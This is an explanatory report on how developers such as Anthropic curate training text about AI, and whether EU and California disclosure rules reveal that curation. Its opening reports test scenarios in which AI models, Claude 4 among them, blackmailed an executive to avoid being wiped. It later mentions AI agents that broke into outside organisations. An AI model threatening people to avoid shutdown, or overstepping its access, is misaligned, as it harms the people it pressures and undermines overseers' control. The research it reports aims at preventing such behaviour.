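In 2025, Anthropic reported on how AI models behave in fictional scenarios that tempt them to act unethically. In one scenario, a model reads a company's email and learns that a man named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe.

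The Anthropic team considered three explanations for the blackmail. Either harmlessness training or training meant to build Claude's skills might have rewarded it by accident, or a gap in the harmlessness training might have left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues think the gap was mostly to blame. Nearly all the harmlessness training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the blackmail scenario gave the model tools and a goal to pursue. They suggest that Claude took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. They write that it had "most likely" picked up those expectations from science fiction.

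The researchers have better evidence for the gap than for the role of science fiction. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved more often when they called the AI something other than Claude, as if it were playing a stock character. In another experiment, further harmlessness training improved the model's behavior, so harmlessness training doesn't seem to have been rewarding blackmail. That experiment left out the training meant to build skills, so it is weaker evidence about whether skills training rewarded blackmail. The team tested the link to science fiction only by adding new stories, not by removing old ones.

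The team gave Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, to a pretrained model not yet trained as an assistant. It prompted the model to write the first stories, about superintelligent AIs that live up to the constitution. None of these stories was specifically about blackmail. A later batch of about 12,000 stories was meant to show good "mental health". The AI in them sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation, and the narrator describes its thoughts.

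The team also had Claude write documents that imitate ordinary web text about Claude and its constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Claude listed about a hundred types of document and divided them into several thousand subtypes, including a French podcast known for its skepticism about AI progress. It then wrote the documents, revised them and scored them for consistency with the constitution, and the team filtered out those that scored poorly.

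The instructions allowed documents to criticize the constitution but ruled out any example of a real AI model acting against it. For example, an invented podcaster could call the constitution naive, as long as Claude behaved well whenever the episode quoted it. So Anthropic selected for how AI systems behave in the text, while allowing a range of opinions about them.

### How well the stories worked

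In the experiments, the team trained one model on these documents after pretraining and then on a general set of chats, and trained a comparison model only on the chats. Fourteen million tokens of stories significantly reduced misbehavior. A mixture of more than 300 million tokens, which included some stories, cut blackmail from over 60% of cases to 25%, and a mixture that emphasized stories cut it from 65% to 19%. Adding the 12,000 mental-health stories, about 30 million tokens, to the team's other documents made misbehavior 1.3 to 3 times rarer. The benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, a step that Tice and colleagues had left out of their experiment.

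These comparisons show that the documents helped, but not that they helped because the AIs in them behaved well. To show that, the team would have needed a model trained on as many stories about badly behaved AIs. This comparison matters because OpenAI found in its own experiment that both hostile and favorable documents could improve a model's behavior. Kutasov and colleagues think the stories' psychological themes matter, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

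Chat examples had a larger effect with less text. A Claude Sonnet 4 model misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advises people on their own ethical dilemmas lowered the rate to about 1%.

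Those chats also show an AI behaving well, but so does most post-training data. If they counted as portrayal curation, nearly every company with a chatbot would be doing it. The stories and the documents about the constitution set Anthropic apart, so they are the data to look for in its filings.

### Which released models trained on them

The percentages above come from experimental models based mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. But Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic applied these techniques to "every production model beginning with Opus 4.5". They say three findings shaped most of the changes to Claude's safety data between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and one of them concerned training on documents about the constitution.

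The statement dates from May 2026, so it can't cover models that Anthropic released later, although the team expected the techniques to keep working on future ones. The team also doesn't specify how many tokens of stories any released model trained on. The training stage is uncertain too, because the documents came after pretraining in the experiments, but one of the published prompts describes them as text that "will be used in pre-training".

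On the scale for grading disclosures, the blog post itself rates "text about AI singled out" for the released models. It also gives the favoured stance and the purpose, but not the amount of text.

### The EU summaries

By 2 December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found nine EU summaries for Claude models. They cover Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5, Haiku 5.5, Mythos Preview, and versions 5 and 5.1 of Mythos and Fable. The lab had found none for Opus 4.1, 4.5 or 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 or 4.6, or Haiku 4.5.

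Three of the missing summaries are for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic says it trained with the new techniques. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 4.5*, almost four months after the EU duty began. Anthropic therefore had to publish summaries for Opus 4.5 and its successors when it released them. Older models have an extension to August 2027, and the lab left them out of its August count of missing summaries.

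Neither of Anthropic's lists included Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, presents them as upgrades. If they count as a new model, their summary was due that day. If Anthropic made them by training the 5.1 model further, it may only need to update the earlier summary, normally within six months.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 23 July, seems typical of the Claude summaries, at least by the lab's grades. The lab has graded eight of them, and seven, including this one, received a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

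Anthropic reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text. If it used 300 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs, the amount used in one of the experiments, they would make up at most 0.003% of the total. It listed "synthetic text" as its own type of content, next to software code and mathematical data, giving it more prominence than OpenAI did in its summary for GPT-6 Astra. It didn't mention fiction, though "short and long-form texts" would include it.

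In the field on synthetic data, Anthropic said it had used synthetic text and images. The template requires the names of the models on the market that generated the data, but Anthropic gave only kinds of model, such as "large language models". It added that some of the data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market.

A reader of the blog post might connect that last remark with the stories, because an unfinished model wrote the first ones. But Anthropic could also have used unreleased models to write math problems, and someone who hadn't read the post would have no reason to think of fiction.

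Anthropic named Common Crawl as a source without explaining how it chose pages from it. It described filtering only for illegal content, through "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Anthropic wrote "Not applicable" in the optional box for other information about data processing, where a company could describe the AI stories it trains on.

The summary is "compatible with curation", because a company that had never written a story about AI could have given the same answers.

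### The system cards

With each major model, Anthropic also publishes a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests. No training-data law specifies what the card's paragraph on training data must include, so Anthropic could mention the stories there without having to decide which field they belong in.

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, that paragraph lists material from the open web, datasets that may or may not be public, and "synthetic data generated by other models". Anthropic cleaned and filtered the data with methods including "deduplication and classification". The classifiers could have sorted documents by how they portray AI, but could just as well have detected spam or poor writing.

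The next paragraph comes closer to disclosing the stories. Anthropic writes there that post-training and fine-tuning aimed to make the model an assistant whose behavior matches the values in Claude's constitution. But it links this purpose to the later stages of training, where most people would expect chat examples and human feedback. If the stories went in during pretraining, as the prompt suggests, they belong under "synthetic data", for which Anthropic gives no purpose.

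Comparing cards over time doesn't help much either. The Claude 4 card, which came before Opus 4.5, listed "data we generated internally at Anthropic", as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. The newer phrase about synthetic data is slightly more specific, but it doesn't reveal that the company had begun training released models on documents about its constitution. Mowshowitz, who reviews each of these cards in detail, found no meaningful change in the training section of the latest one (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

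### The California disclosure and its critic

Anthropic's California disclosure is longer than OpenAI's. It goes through the law's topics one by one and explains each answer, as Goodwin notes, but it doesn't identify any specific dataset. Anthropic reports using synthetic data, and the purposes Goodwin quotes concern privacy, such as using tools to "obfuscate sensitive data".

The document divides the data into text, images, human preference data (people's choices between better and worse answers) and "safety and adversarial data". Stories about trustworthy AIs could count as text or as safety and adversarial data. Few readers would guess the second, since "adversarial data" usually means attempts to trick a model into misbehaving.

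Tyler Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues that Anthropic put little effort into its disclosure. He ran the document through Pangram, an AI-writing detector, which classified all of it as AI-generated. Pangram's makers claim that it wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, and Johnston puts the chance that an AI wrote the disclosure at about 99.99%. The error rate alone can't establish that figure, which also depends on how common AI-written disclosures are. The file's title still begins with "[DRAFT]".

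Who wrote the document matters less than whether it is accurate and complete, and here Johnston has more specific complaints:

- Anthropic gives the amount of data as "billions of tokens", which he considers far too low.
- For the dates of collection, it refers readers to its model and system cards, but he couldn't find them in the card for Opus 4.7.
- It doesn't give the dates when it first used the datasets, although the law requires them.
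- It says that the data may include aggregate consumer information "to the extent such information is present", which is true of any dataset.
- It leaves out the printed books that it bought and scanned, and the pirated ones that came to light in court.
- It doesn't list audio, although Claude has a voice mode.

Anthropic's EU summary for Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens, so "billions" was at best a very loose description. The summary also lists "acquired physical texts" as a source, which supports Johnston's point about scanned books. It marks audio as "Not applicable", so his suspicion about voice recordings looks mistaken, at least for that model. But it lists speech-to-text models among the sources of synthetic data, so Anthropic may have trained on transcripts.

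Johnston anticipates Anthropic's obvious defence, that California requires only a high-level summary. This defence is stronger for the pirated books than for the missing dates. The phrase "may include material covered by third-party intellectual property rights" arguably covers the books, but the law lists dates as a separate item. Johnston also concedes that Anthropic's disclosure may be the best among its peers.

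He does not mention the stories about AI. He complains that readers learn nothing about the overall composition of the data that shapes Claude's behavior, but his detailed objections concern items the law lists, such as sources, numbers and dates.

The table sets the filings beside the blog post.

| Document | Synthetic text | Filtering | Purpose | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary for Opus 5 | Used; some came from unreleased Anthropic models | Illegal content only | None given for synthetic text | Compatible with curation |
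| California disclosure | Used | Tools that obscure sensitive data | Privacy | Compatible with curation |
| System card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "generated by other models" | "deduplication and classification" | The constitution's values, but only for post-training and fine-tuning | Compatible with curation |
| *Teaching Claude Why* | Stories and other documents about well-behaved AIs | Generated documents scored against the constitution | To change how the model expects an AI to behave | Text about AI singled out, with stance and purpose |

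### Would complete answers have revealed the stories?

Anthropic's filings might fail to mention the stories because the laws don't require it, or because Anthropic answered badly. One way to tell is to ask whether the filings would mention the stories if the company corrected every fault its critics have found.

In the EU summary, Anthropic would name its other large public datasets, list the websites it scraped and explain how it selected pages from Common Crawl. It would also name the models that generated its synthetic text. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* points out that these names are missing. Readers might then learn that an earlier Claude model wrote some of the training text for Opus 5, but they still wouldn't know whether that text was stories, code or math problems. Naming fiction among the types of content would help a little, but Anthropic could do so on the basis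 of novels alone.

Readers might expect the data processing section to describe curation. The lab scored that section, including its "Not applicable" entry, at 90% for transparency, which left Anthropic little to correct.

A better California disclosure would list trillions of tokens instead of billions and include dates, scanned books and a clear answer about consumer information, but none of that concerns the AI stories. The filings don't show the stories mainly because the laws don't require that information, though Anthropic's answers fall short in other ways.

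The exception is California's requirement to describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose. A specific answer would include the fact that Anthropic wrote the documents to improve Claude's behavior. AB 2013 probably lets the company give one general sentence about all its datasets, but consumers would learn little from that about a chatbot whose maker wrote fiction to shape its character.

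Both laws leave room for trade secrets, but confidentiality is a poor explanation because Anthropic had published its method and some of its prompts more than two months before it filed the summary for Opus 5. It may have treated the form as paperwork about copyright and personal data, which is mostly what the European Commission designed it for.

OpenAI is a weaker test case than Anthropic, because outsiders don't know whether its released models trained on the kind of stories it tested in research. Its summary for GPT-6 Astra is also "compatible with curation", and if anything contains a stronger hint than Anthropic's, since OpenAI mentions generating synthetic data for safety. A reader with only the two summaries might well guess that OpenAI, rather than Anthropic, had announced that it trains its released models on stories about good AIs.

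Anthropic could have linked to *Teaching Claude Why* in the optional box. Readers would then have had three of the four facts, all except the amount of such text in Opus 5's training data.

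## Can regulators or outside researchers find out in other ways?

The AI Act requires most developers to write a second, confidential document about each model, which, unlike the public summary, must cover how they filtered and selected their training data. People who can't see that document can study models whose developers release the data, or test a closed model and try to infer from its answers how its data was chosen.

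### The confidential documentation

Article 53(1)(a) requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the minimum contents, which include "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)", how the developer obtained and selected the data, its methods for detecting unsuitable sources and identifiable biases, and the rationale for its key design choices. The documentation should therefore contain much of what the Commission kept out of the public summary.

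The European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) helps developers comply with requirements such as Annex XI. It has 21 listed signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta isn't on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so both have to meet Annex XI in some other way. Signatories can use the Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which has several boxes where they might disclose how they curate text about AI.

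| Field | Recommended length | Who may see it | Where curation might come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| How data was obtained and selected | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities | Selection by stance; the models and methods behind synthetic text |
| Data curation methodologies | 300 words | The same, plus companies that build on the model | Filtering by stance |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities | Filtering, if the developer considers hostile text unsuitable for the model's intended uses |
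| Measures to detect biases | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities | Filtering or new stories, if the developer thinks the web is biased against AI |
| Decision rationale | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities | The purpose |
| Number of data points | At least two significant figures for the AI Office, one for national authorities | AI Office, national authorities | Nothing, because the figure is a total |

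The total would help little. To two significant figures, the invented deleter's 19.8 trillion tokens and the storyteller's 20.2 trillion are both 20 trillion.

How much the other boxes reveal depends on how much the developer chooses to write. A company with 30 processing steps has about ten words for each if it keeps to the recommended length. The Open Data Institute, a nonprofit in London, argued in *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* that open text boxes like these allow sparse answers, and proposed specific criteria for describing steps such as data curation. Without such criteria, a developer could write just "we filtered for quality and safety" in the curation box, as it can on the public form.

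The AI Office can ask developers follow-up questions. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request a developer's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. The Commission must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the developer risks a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply.

The Office would therefore need to connect a question about stories of deceptive AI systems to some duty in the Act. It can do so easily, because the file must explain how the developer selected its data, and the Office can ask what "safety" covered to judge whether that explanation is complete. Developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale, must also describe in detail, where applicable, how they adapted the model, "including alignment and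 fine-tuning". A company that commissions stories to make its model honest is doing alignment work, even if it mixes the stories into pretraining.

If the replies are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since August 2026, lists the kinds of access the Office may demand, such as source code, model weights and "all levels of access granted to employees".

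The list doesn't mention training data. It is open-ended, and "source code" might include the scripts that filter text. But the power concerns access to the model, and a developer could argue that its training text isn't part of the model. Evaluators with an employee's access could perhaps test the version from before post-training, where the influence of pretraining text is easier to see, but it is also unsettled whether they may demand an earlier version.

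### Would the AI Office learn the four facts, and could it publish them?

The Office would probably learn from the file alone that the developer filters its text and generates some of it, which is only "compatible with curation". A frank developer would also mention the stance and the purpose. If the Office sent a follow-up request, it could learn all four facts, including the amount, because a developer can count the documents its filter removed or the stories its model wrote.

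But the Office has to think to ask how developers curate text about AI. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office wrote to both companies after their AI agents broke into outside organizations, and that it had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. The Office evidently asks for more detail on subjects that worry it, but portrayals of AI don't appear to be among them.

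The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to make such a request, and a panel member who studies self-fulfilling misalignment might want one. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also launched a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool. An employee could use the whistleblower tool to report a filter that the company left out of its documentation, which could also prompt a request. The report would have to be about the incomplete documentation, since filtering out hostile stories is legal.

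Sharing the answer with the public is harder. Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), authorities must protect trade secrets, request only strictly necessary data, and delete it once they no longer need it. Margoni and King (2026) emphasize that this secrecy has limits, because the article refers to the exceptions in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive. One exception protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, but it doesn't easily cover someone who reveals a lawful filter.

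The Commission has broader powers once it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. It can make the company justify each claim of secrecy and supply a redacted version. It can also disclose information if it isn't really secret or if there is an "overriding interest" in disclosing it. The company has a week to object, and the Commission can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision. The public would therefore be most likely to learn about a filter if the developer had also broken a rule.

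Outside such proceedings, the Office could probably publish a combined finding, for example that 5 of 20 developers select text by how it depicts AI. This would not expose any single company's method, and readers would no longer have to guess how much weight to give a phrase like "filtered for quality and safety".

Developers may publish the file themselves. The code's *Transparency Chapter*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, only encourages signatories to consider doing so, but it commits them to keeping old versions until ten years after a model's release. The record should therefore still exist if lawmakers or courts become interested later.

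Companies that build products on a model get part of the file without going through the AI Office. The European Commission's *Annex 12* entitles them to information on the type and origin of the data and on curation methodologies. They can also request whatever else they need to understand the model's limitations, and signatories normally have to reply within 14 days. A company making a teaching tool about technology policy, for example, would have good reason to ask whether the developer had removed criticism of AI. It might get a useful answer, but confidentiality safeguards would limit what it could pass on.

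None of this applies to most open-source models. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on its use, but not its training data. The developer can therefore keep the data secret and, unless the model poses systemic risk, write no confidential file. The public summary may then be the only account of the training data that the Act requires.

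### Models with public training data

Some developers, including the makers of Olmo 3, also release their data and filter code, so outsiders can check directly whether they selected text based on how it portrays AI. The code is the best evidence of intent. Researchers could see a rule that deletes pages containing "rogue AI", and could tell that a rule deleting very short pages isn't aimed at AI, even if it removes some text about AI. Classifiers are harder to inspect because a researcher would also need to read the examples they were trained on.

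Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, released a small model called SmolLM3 in July 2025 and published the share of text from each source at each of three pretraining stages. Web text fell from 85% in the first stage to 63% in the last, while code rose from 12% to 24% and math from 3% to 13%. These shares show what the company emphasized late in training. If it had included a collection of AI stories, that collection would have appeared as a separate source.

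Part of SmolLM3's web text comes from FineWeb-Edu. Hugging Face made this dataset by running a classifier for educational value over FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, and kept about 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. Both datasets are public, so outside researchers can compare them to see what a widely used quality filter does to text about AI.

The Swiss AI Initiative trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens and published the scripts that prepared them. It filtered out toxic text and removed pages from sites that now refuse AI crawlers, even when an older crawl had collected them. If newspapers refuse crawlers more often than software companies do, this rule would have removed more journalism about AI than marketing about it. Researchers can use the scripts to measure any such side effect of respecting publishers' wishes.

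The AI Accountability Lab gave good grades to the EU summaries for Apertus and SmolLM3, but anyone interested in text about AI would learn far more from the training data itself. Olmo 3, probably the most thoroughly documented of the three models, isn't on the lab's list of published summaries or its list of missing ones.

### How to measure a shift in stance

A researcher who wants to know whether the educational filter tilted FineWeb's text about AI could proceed like this:

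1. Take random samples from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, which differ mainly by the one filter. If either contains duplicates, remove them first. Otherwise a news story about a dangerous chatbot that appeared on 200 sites would count 200 times.
2. Search both samples for a broad list of AI terms, then have a language model discard the false hits. There will be many, as there were with the blocklist that Tice and colleagues used.
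3. Write definitions of hostile, favourable and neutral. Have two people label several hundred documents independently and see how often they agree. Then have a language model label the rest, and check its labels against theirs.
4. Count the hostile and favourable documents in each sample. For a model's final mix, multiply each document by the number of times the developer repeated it.
5. Repeat the exercise for another technology that people argue about, such as nuclear power. If the filter favours cheerful text about reactors too, it probably has a general taste for that kind of writing.

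If a filter keeps a share *h* of hostile documents and a share *f* of favourable ones, it multiplies the ratio of hostile to favourable documents by *h*/*f*. For the company whose quality filter accidentally tilted its text, *h*/*f* was 40%/60%, or two-thirds, which took the ratio from 3:1 to 2:1. Upsampling fits the same formula, since including favourable documents six times makes *f* equal to 6 and cuts the ratio to a sixth.

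A shift from 3:1 to 2:1 in the ratio of hostile to favorable documents is easy to detect. It lowers the hostile share of documents that take a side from 75% to 67%, and a sample of about 460 such documents from each collection would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a drop from 75% to 74% with the same reliability would require about 30,000 from each.

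Even the larger study is cheap. If one web page in 100 is about AI and takes a side, the researcher needs 3 million pages from each of the two collections. If the keyword search flags 9% of them, about the same share as the blocklist did, a language model has to read 540,000 pages, or about 540 million tokens at a thousand tokens a page. This would cost $270 at the rate Tice and colleagues paid to generate text, $500 per billion tokens. Human labelling is likely to cost more, since two people each reading 1,000 documents at three minutes per document would need 100 hours in total.

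### Where the measurement can mislead

Labelling errors can make a shift look smaller than it is. If the language model mislabels 10% of hostile texts as favourable and 10% of favourable texts as hostile, a drop of 8.3 percentage points looks like a drop of 6.7. Errors that depend on writing style are worse, because they can create the appearance of a shift where there is none. For example, a language model might label a hostile essay as neutral when it is written in dry academic prose. An educational filter keeps more dry prose, so hostile text would seem to become rarer even if the filter treated both stances alike.

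Stance is also hard to define for long documents. A novel may have both a murderous computer and a loyal one, and an essay may quote a frightening prediction only to reject it. The researcher must then choose between counting documents and counting tokens. Filtering out a few long novels hostile to AI hardly changes the document count but may change the token count a lot.

The input to the earliest filters is Common Crawl itself. A researcher can run Olmo 3's published rules on a sample of it, but can't repeat the deduplication that way, because most copies of a page are outside the sample. Synthetic documents have no earlier version, so a researcher has to read them, or the prompts that produced them, to find out what the developer wanted from them.

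Finally, even if researchers can show that a developer filtered its training text, they still don't know whether the filtering changed the model. Testing that means training two models that differ only in whether their training text was filtered, as Tice and colleagues did, and this costs far more than labelling text.

These studies could make the phrases in OpenAI's and Google's filings more informative, though they can't reveal what either company did to its own text. For example, if ten public quality filters barely changed the balance of text about AI, "filtered for quality" would be a poor explanation for a large skew in any developer's data.

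### Testing a closed model from outside

When a company releases neither data nor documentation, outsiders can still test its model. They can give it scenarios like those in the experiment by Tice and colleagues and count how often it picks the worse action. If it very rarely does, its developer may have trained it on stories about trustworthy AIs.

The experiment shows that inferring a model's training text from its behavior is unreliable. After post-training, the model trained on extra hostile documents behaved better than the one trained on unfiltered text, so an outsider relying on behavior would have mixed up the two.

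Models trained on different data can also behave in much the same way. Tice and colleagues added the favourable documents to filtered text for one model and to unfiltered text for another, and the two performed about equally well. Their answers wouldn't reveal whether the developer had removed anything.

Companies also put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. In the experiment, a system prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless further lowered the rate of misaligned answers, with no change to the training data. A chatbot's polite, cautious behavior may therefore come from pretraining text, post-training examples or the system prompt. Researchers can rule out the system prompt if the company lets them use the model without one. They can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training only if they can get the version from before post-training,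 which makers of closed models rarely provide.

Gaps in a model's knowledge might be better evidence of filtering than its behavior. A researcher could collect pairs of equally well-known stories, one with a treacherous AI and one with a loyal one, turn off the model's web search and ask detailed questions about the plots. A model that answered much more accurately about the loyal AIs might have trained on filtered text. This test would work best for a filter that removed entire books and their reviews. It would probably miss a filter that removed much less, since a model can learn the plot of a famous novel from an encyclopedia article.

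Models sometimes reproduce, word for word, text that developers added to their training data. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a long document about the character and values Anthropic wanted it to have. He ran the model many times and kept the passages that recurred across runs. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it. An outsider had therefore found text about AI in a closed model's training data months before Anthropic's EU summaries appeared. The method worked because the model had nearly memorized the document. Thousands of different stories, each used only once or twice in training, would be much harder to recover.

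### Inferring which documents a model trained on

Researchers can test more systematically whether a model has seen a document by using membership inference. They usually measure how well the model predicts the document's words, since models tend to predict text they trained on slightly better. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several such methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters whose training data are public. Most did barely better than guessing. Some apparent successes in earlier work came from comparing old training documents with newer documents the model had not trained on, so the methods were partly detecting the documents' dates.

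Better methods help somewhat. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many comparison models on different subsets of the data to learn how much training on a document changes a model's predictions. In realistic conditions, with models of up to a billion parameters, their method scored a random training document above a random outside one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider couldn't afford to train such comparison models for a system the size of GPT-6 Astra.

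Testing whether a model trained on a whole collection is easier than testing for a single document, because many weak signals add up. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) correctly distinguished text a model had trained on from similar text it hadn't, across different parts of a large public corpus and with no false positives. A researcher could use this approach to check whether a company trained on the public collection of AI stories from the alignment experiment. They would need similar stories that the model had definitely never seen, which they could produce with the published recipe. They would also need the probabilities the model assigns to each word, and companies often restrict access to these.

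This approach works better for added text than for deleted text. If a model shows no sign of having been trained on a forum about the dangers of AI, the reason is as unclear as when the forum is missing from a list of domains. The model may even have been trained on the forum, but too lightly to leave a detectable trace. Models memorize repeated documents more readily, so if a company included each favourable story six times, the repetition would not appear on the EU form but might be detectable in the model.

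Researchers can also estimate parts of the data mix from the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary by merging the most frequent pairs of characters first, so the order of the merges reveals what kinds of text it learned from. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that about 60% of the text behind GPT-3.5's was code. But companies may train the tokenizer and the model on different text. Hostile and favourable stories about AI also use nearly the same words, so a change in their balance would hardly affect the merges.

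### Courts and research papers

Lawsuits can force developers to reveal information that disclosure forms don't require. In the American procedure called discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents, which could include filter code or messages about why a team chose it. But the current cases are mostly about copyright, so the plaintiffs' lawyers want to know which books a company copied, not whether it favored books that portray AI as friendly. Courts also often seal the documents produced in discovery. The text that shaped a chatbot's behavior would be more relevant in a lawsuit over harm caused by that behavior.

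So far, outsiders have learned the most about closed models from research that companies chose to publish, such as Anthropic's post about its AI stories. But companies choose which results to share, and they have more reason to publish a method that made a model safer than one that only made it describe AI more favorably.

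## Why do the laws not ask about curation, and could they?

The European Commission designed its template for people who might want to exercise a legal right, and a developer that removes stories about treacherous AI systems doesn't normally infringe anyone's rights. California's legislators planned to make developers describe how they cleaned their data, but dropped the plan under pressure from business. Both laws are also older than most of the evidence that text about AI affects how models behave. AB 2013 dates from 2024 and the EU template from July 2025, while Tice and colleagues first posted their experiment in January 2026 and Anthropic described its stories in May 2026.

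Lawmakers could add a question about curation now. The main obstacle is trade secrecy in Europe and the First Amendment in California. A pending lawsuit by xAI may settle how much an American state can make developers disclose.

### Who the EU form is for

The European Commission's notice lists interests beyond copyright, personal data and research. Companies that build on a model can judge how diverse its data are and correct for gaps that might lead to discrimination. Users and rival companies can find out whether a developer trained on another company's model or on its own customers' data.

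The fields follow these interests closely. Developers have to name the models that generated their synthetic text because the Commission wanted to expose distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output. It had no similar reason to ask what the text was about. A novelist may have a claim if a developer trains on her novel about robots, but she has much less reason to complain if the developer filters it out.

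Researchers might well want to know about such a filter, but the Commission required specific detail only where people need it to exercise their rights. It reached this position after a long consultation, in which the AI Office received more than 430 responses between 30 July and 18 September 2024 and then presented a preliminary approach to the participants in its code of practice. The final template reflects comments from 111 stakeholders, including developers, business associations, rights holders, academics and public authorities.

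Rights holders have a strong case for more detail. An author who suspects that a developer trained on her book can't confirm it from a list of domains, and the recommended procedure for asking the developer is voluntary. The Commission answers that a list of individual works would go beyond the "summary" the Act requires. Among civil society groups, Open Future proposed a stricter template, and the Open Data Institute wanted specific criteria for describing curation, though in the confidential documentation.

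Developers object that their choice of data distinguishes their models. xAI makes this argument most fully in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in an American case. The company calls its training process "the secret sauce" and argues that disclosure would give its advantage to rivals, leaving companies less reason to develop new training methods.

This argument is persuasive for an exact recipe and much less so for a sentence explaining why a developer removed some text. But the two sides have mostly argued about disclosing the names of works and websites used in training, and a list of those names wouldn't explain why others were missing.

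### xAI's lawsuit against California

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On 16 January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law while the case continued.

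xAI argues that California is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak and by discriminating by viewpoint. It also argues that the law is too vague for a developer to tell what it has to publish, and that the law violates the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that the secrets xAI says it would lose include how its datasets further its models' intended purpose. A frank developer might mention stories about trustworthy AI systems when describing this.

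The speech claim depends largely on which test the judges apply:

- Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive this.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts generally apply to commercial speech, the state needs a substantial interest and a law that reasonably serves it.
- The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a Supreme Court case of 1985 about lawyers who advertised that clients would owe no fee if they lost. The state could make these lawyers add that the clients might still owe court costs. Under this test, a state can require factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome.

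Federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He found that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and concluded that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. He relied on a 2025 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. That decision upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report and justify their prices. The court treated the reports as commercial speech because they gave buyers economic information about particular products.

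xAI appealed. Its opening brief called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the law required "classic commercial speech", as MLex reported, and that xAI hadn't identified a single specific trade secret it would have to publish. In September, xAI answered that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

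xAI's most serious argument is that California's position would let a state demand any information that might affect a purchase, which could be almost anything. Shoppers might like to know, for example, how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag, or what a carmaker privately thinks of a competitor's SUV.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that supports California in the case with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summaries to ingredient labels. Companies often have to publish facts they would rather keep quiet, such as the saturated fat in a snack or the dangerous interactions of a drug. The group notes that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients while arguing about trade secrets at a February hearing. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* likewise supports a relaxed test for laws that require accurate product information.

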